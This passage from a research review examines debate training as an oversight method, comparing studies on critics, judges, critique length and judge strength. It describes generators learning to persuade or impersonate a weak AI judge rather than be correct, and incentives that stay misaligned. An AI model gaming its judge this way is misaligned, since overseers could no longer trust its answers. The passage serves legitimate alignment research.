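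- **Length of the critiques.** Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the judge when it had no word limit, so the limits are probably a large part of the explanation.
- **Strength of the judge.** Kenton and colleagues' own weakened judge was easier to bluff, which suggests that a less capable judge makes this failure more likely.

The critic speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because it also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Neither group varied all these factors separately.

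### Whether the critic needs to learn

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not train the critics, and the results were similar to or worse than those without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It generated 50 solutions to each of ten programming problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the generator always used the best-scoring of several solutions. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Giving the judge an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques produced no measurable further gain, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

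The two findings may differ because selection is much weaker than training. A policy that only selects among its existing answers cannot gradually develop a trick, such as impersonating the judge, and then use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A critic that never changes may handle the policy's original mistakes well but fail to counter a trick the policy learns later.

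Changing the rules of debate does not necessarily fix the incentives either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the prover–estimator game with rewards designed to match the theory's assumptions. They report that the incentives were still misaligned.

### Human judges, open-ended tasks and chance-level items

In all of these experiments, the judge was a language model. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on human judgments of earlier debates, but people did not judge the new ones. Human raters are too slow to vote eight times on every solution in a long training run, so a developer would probably train an AI judge to imitate them, and that judge could learn the raters' shared errors. Nobody has repeated Wen and colleagues' human study with a policy trained through debate. Such a study would show whether the mistakes a critic misses are also harder for people to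 catch.

The tasks also had answers that a program or an answer key could check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions. For those questions, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing gold labels with a more powerful AI judge, but this would miss any errors that the two judges share.

No experiment has tested debate training on items where the judge performs at chance without the debate. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge could solve two thirds of the problems by itself, and they did not report separate results for the other third. Their weakened judge is the closest case, but it was not necessarily at chance.

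Debate training may have trouble getting started on such items. The critic learns to make valid objections only if they win more often than false ones, so the judge must already be able to tell the two apart to some extent. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims. If the judge can't check them, training rewards the critic for objections that sound convincing and the generator for solutions that withstand them, whether or not the objections or solutions are correct.
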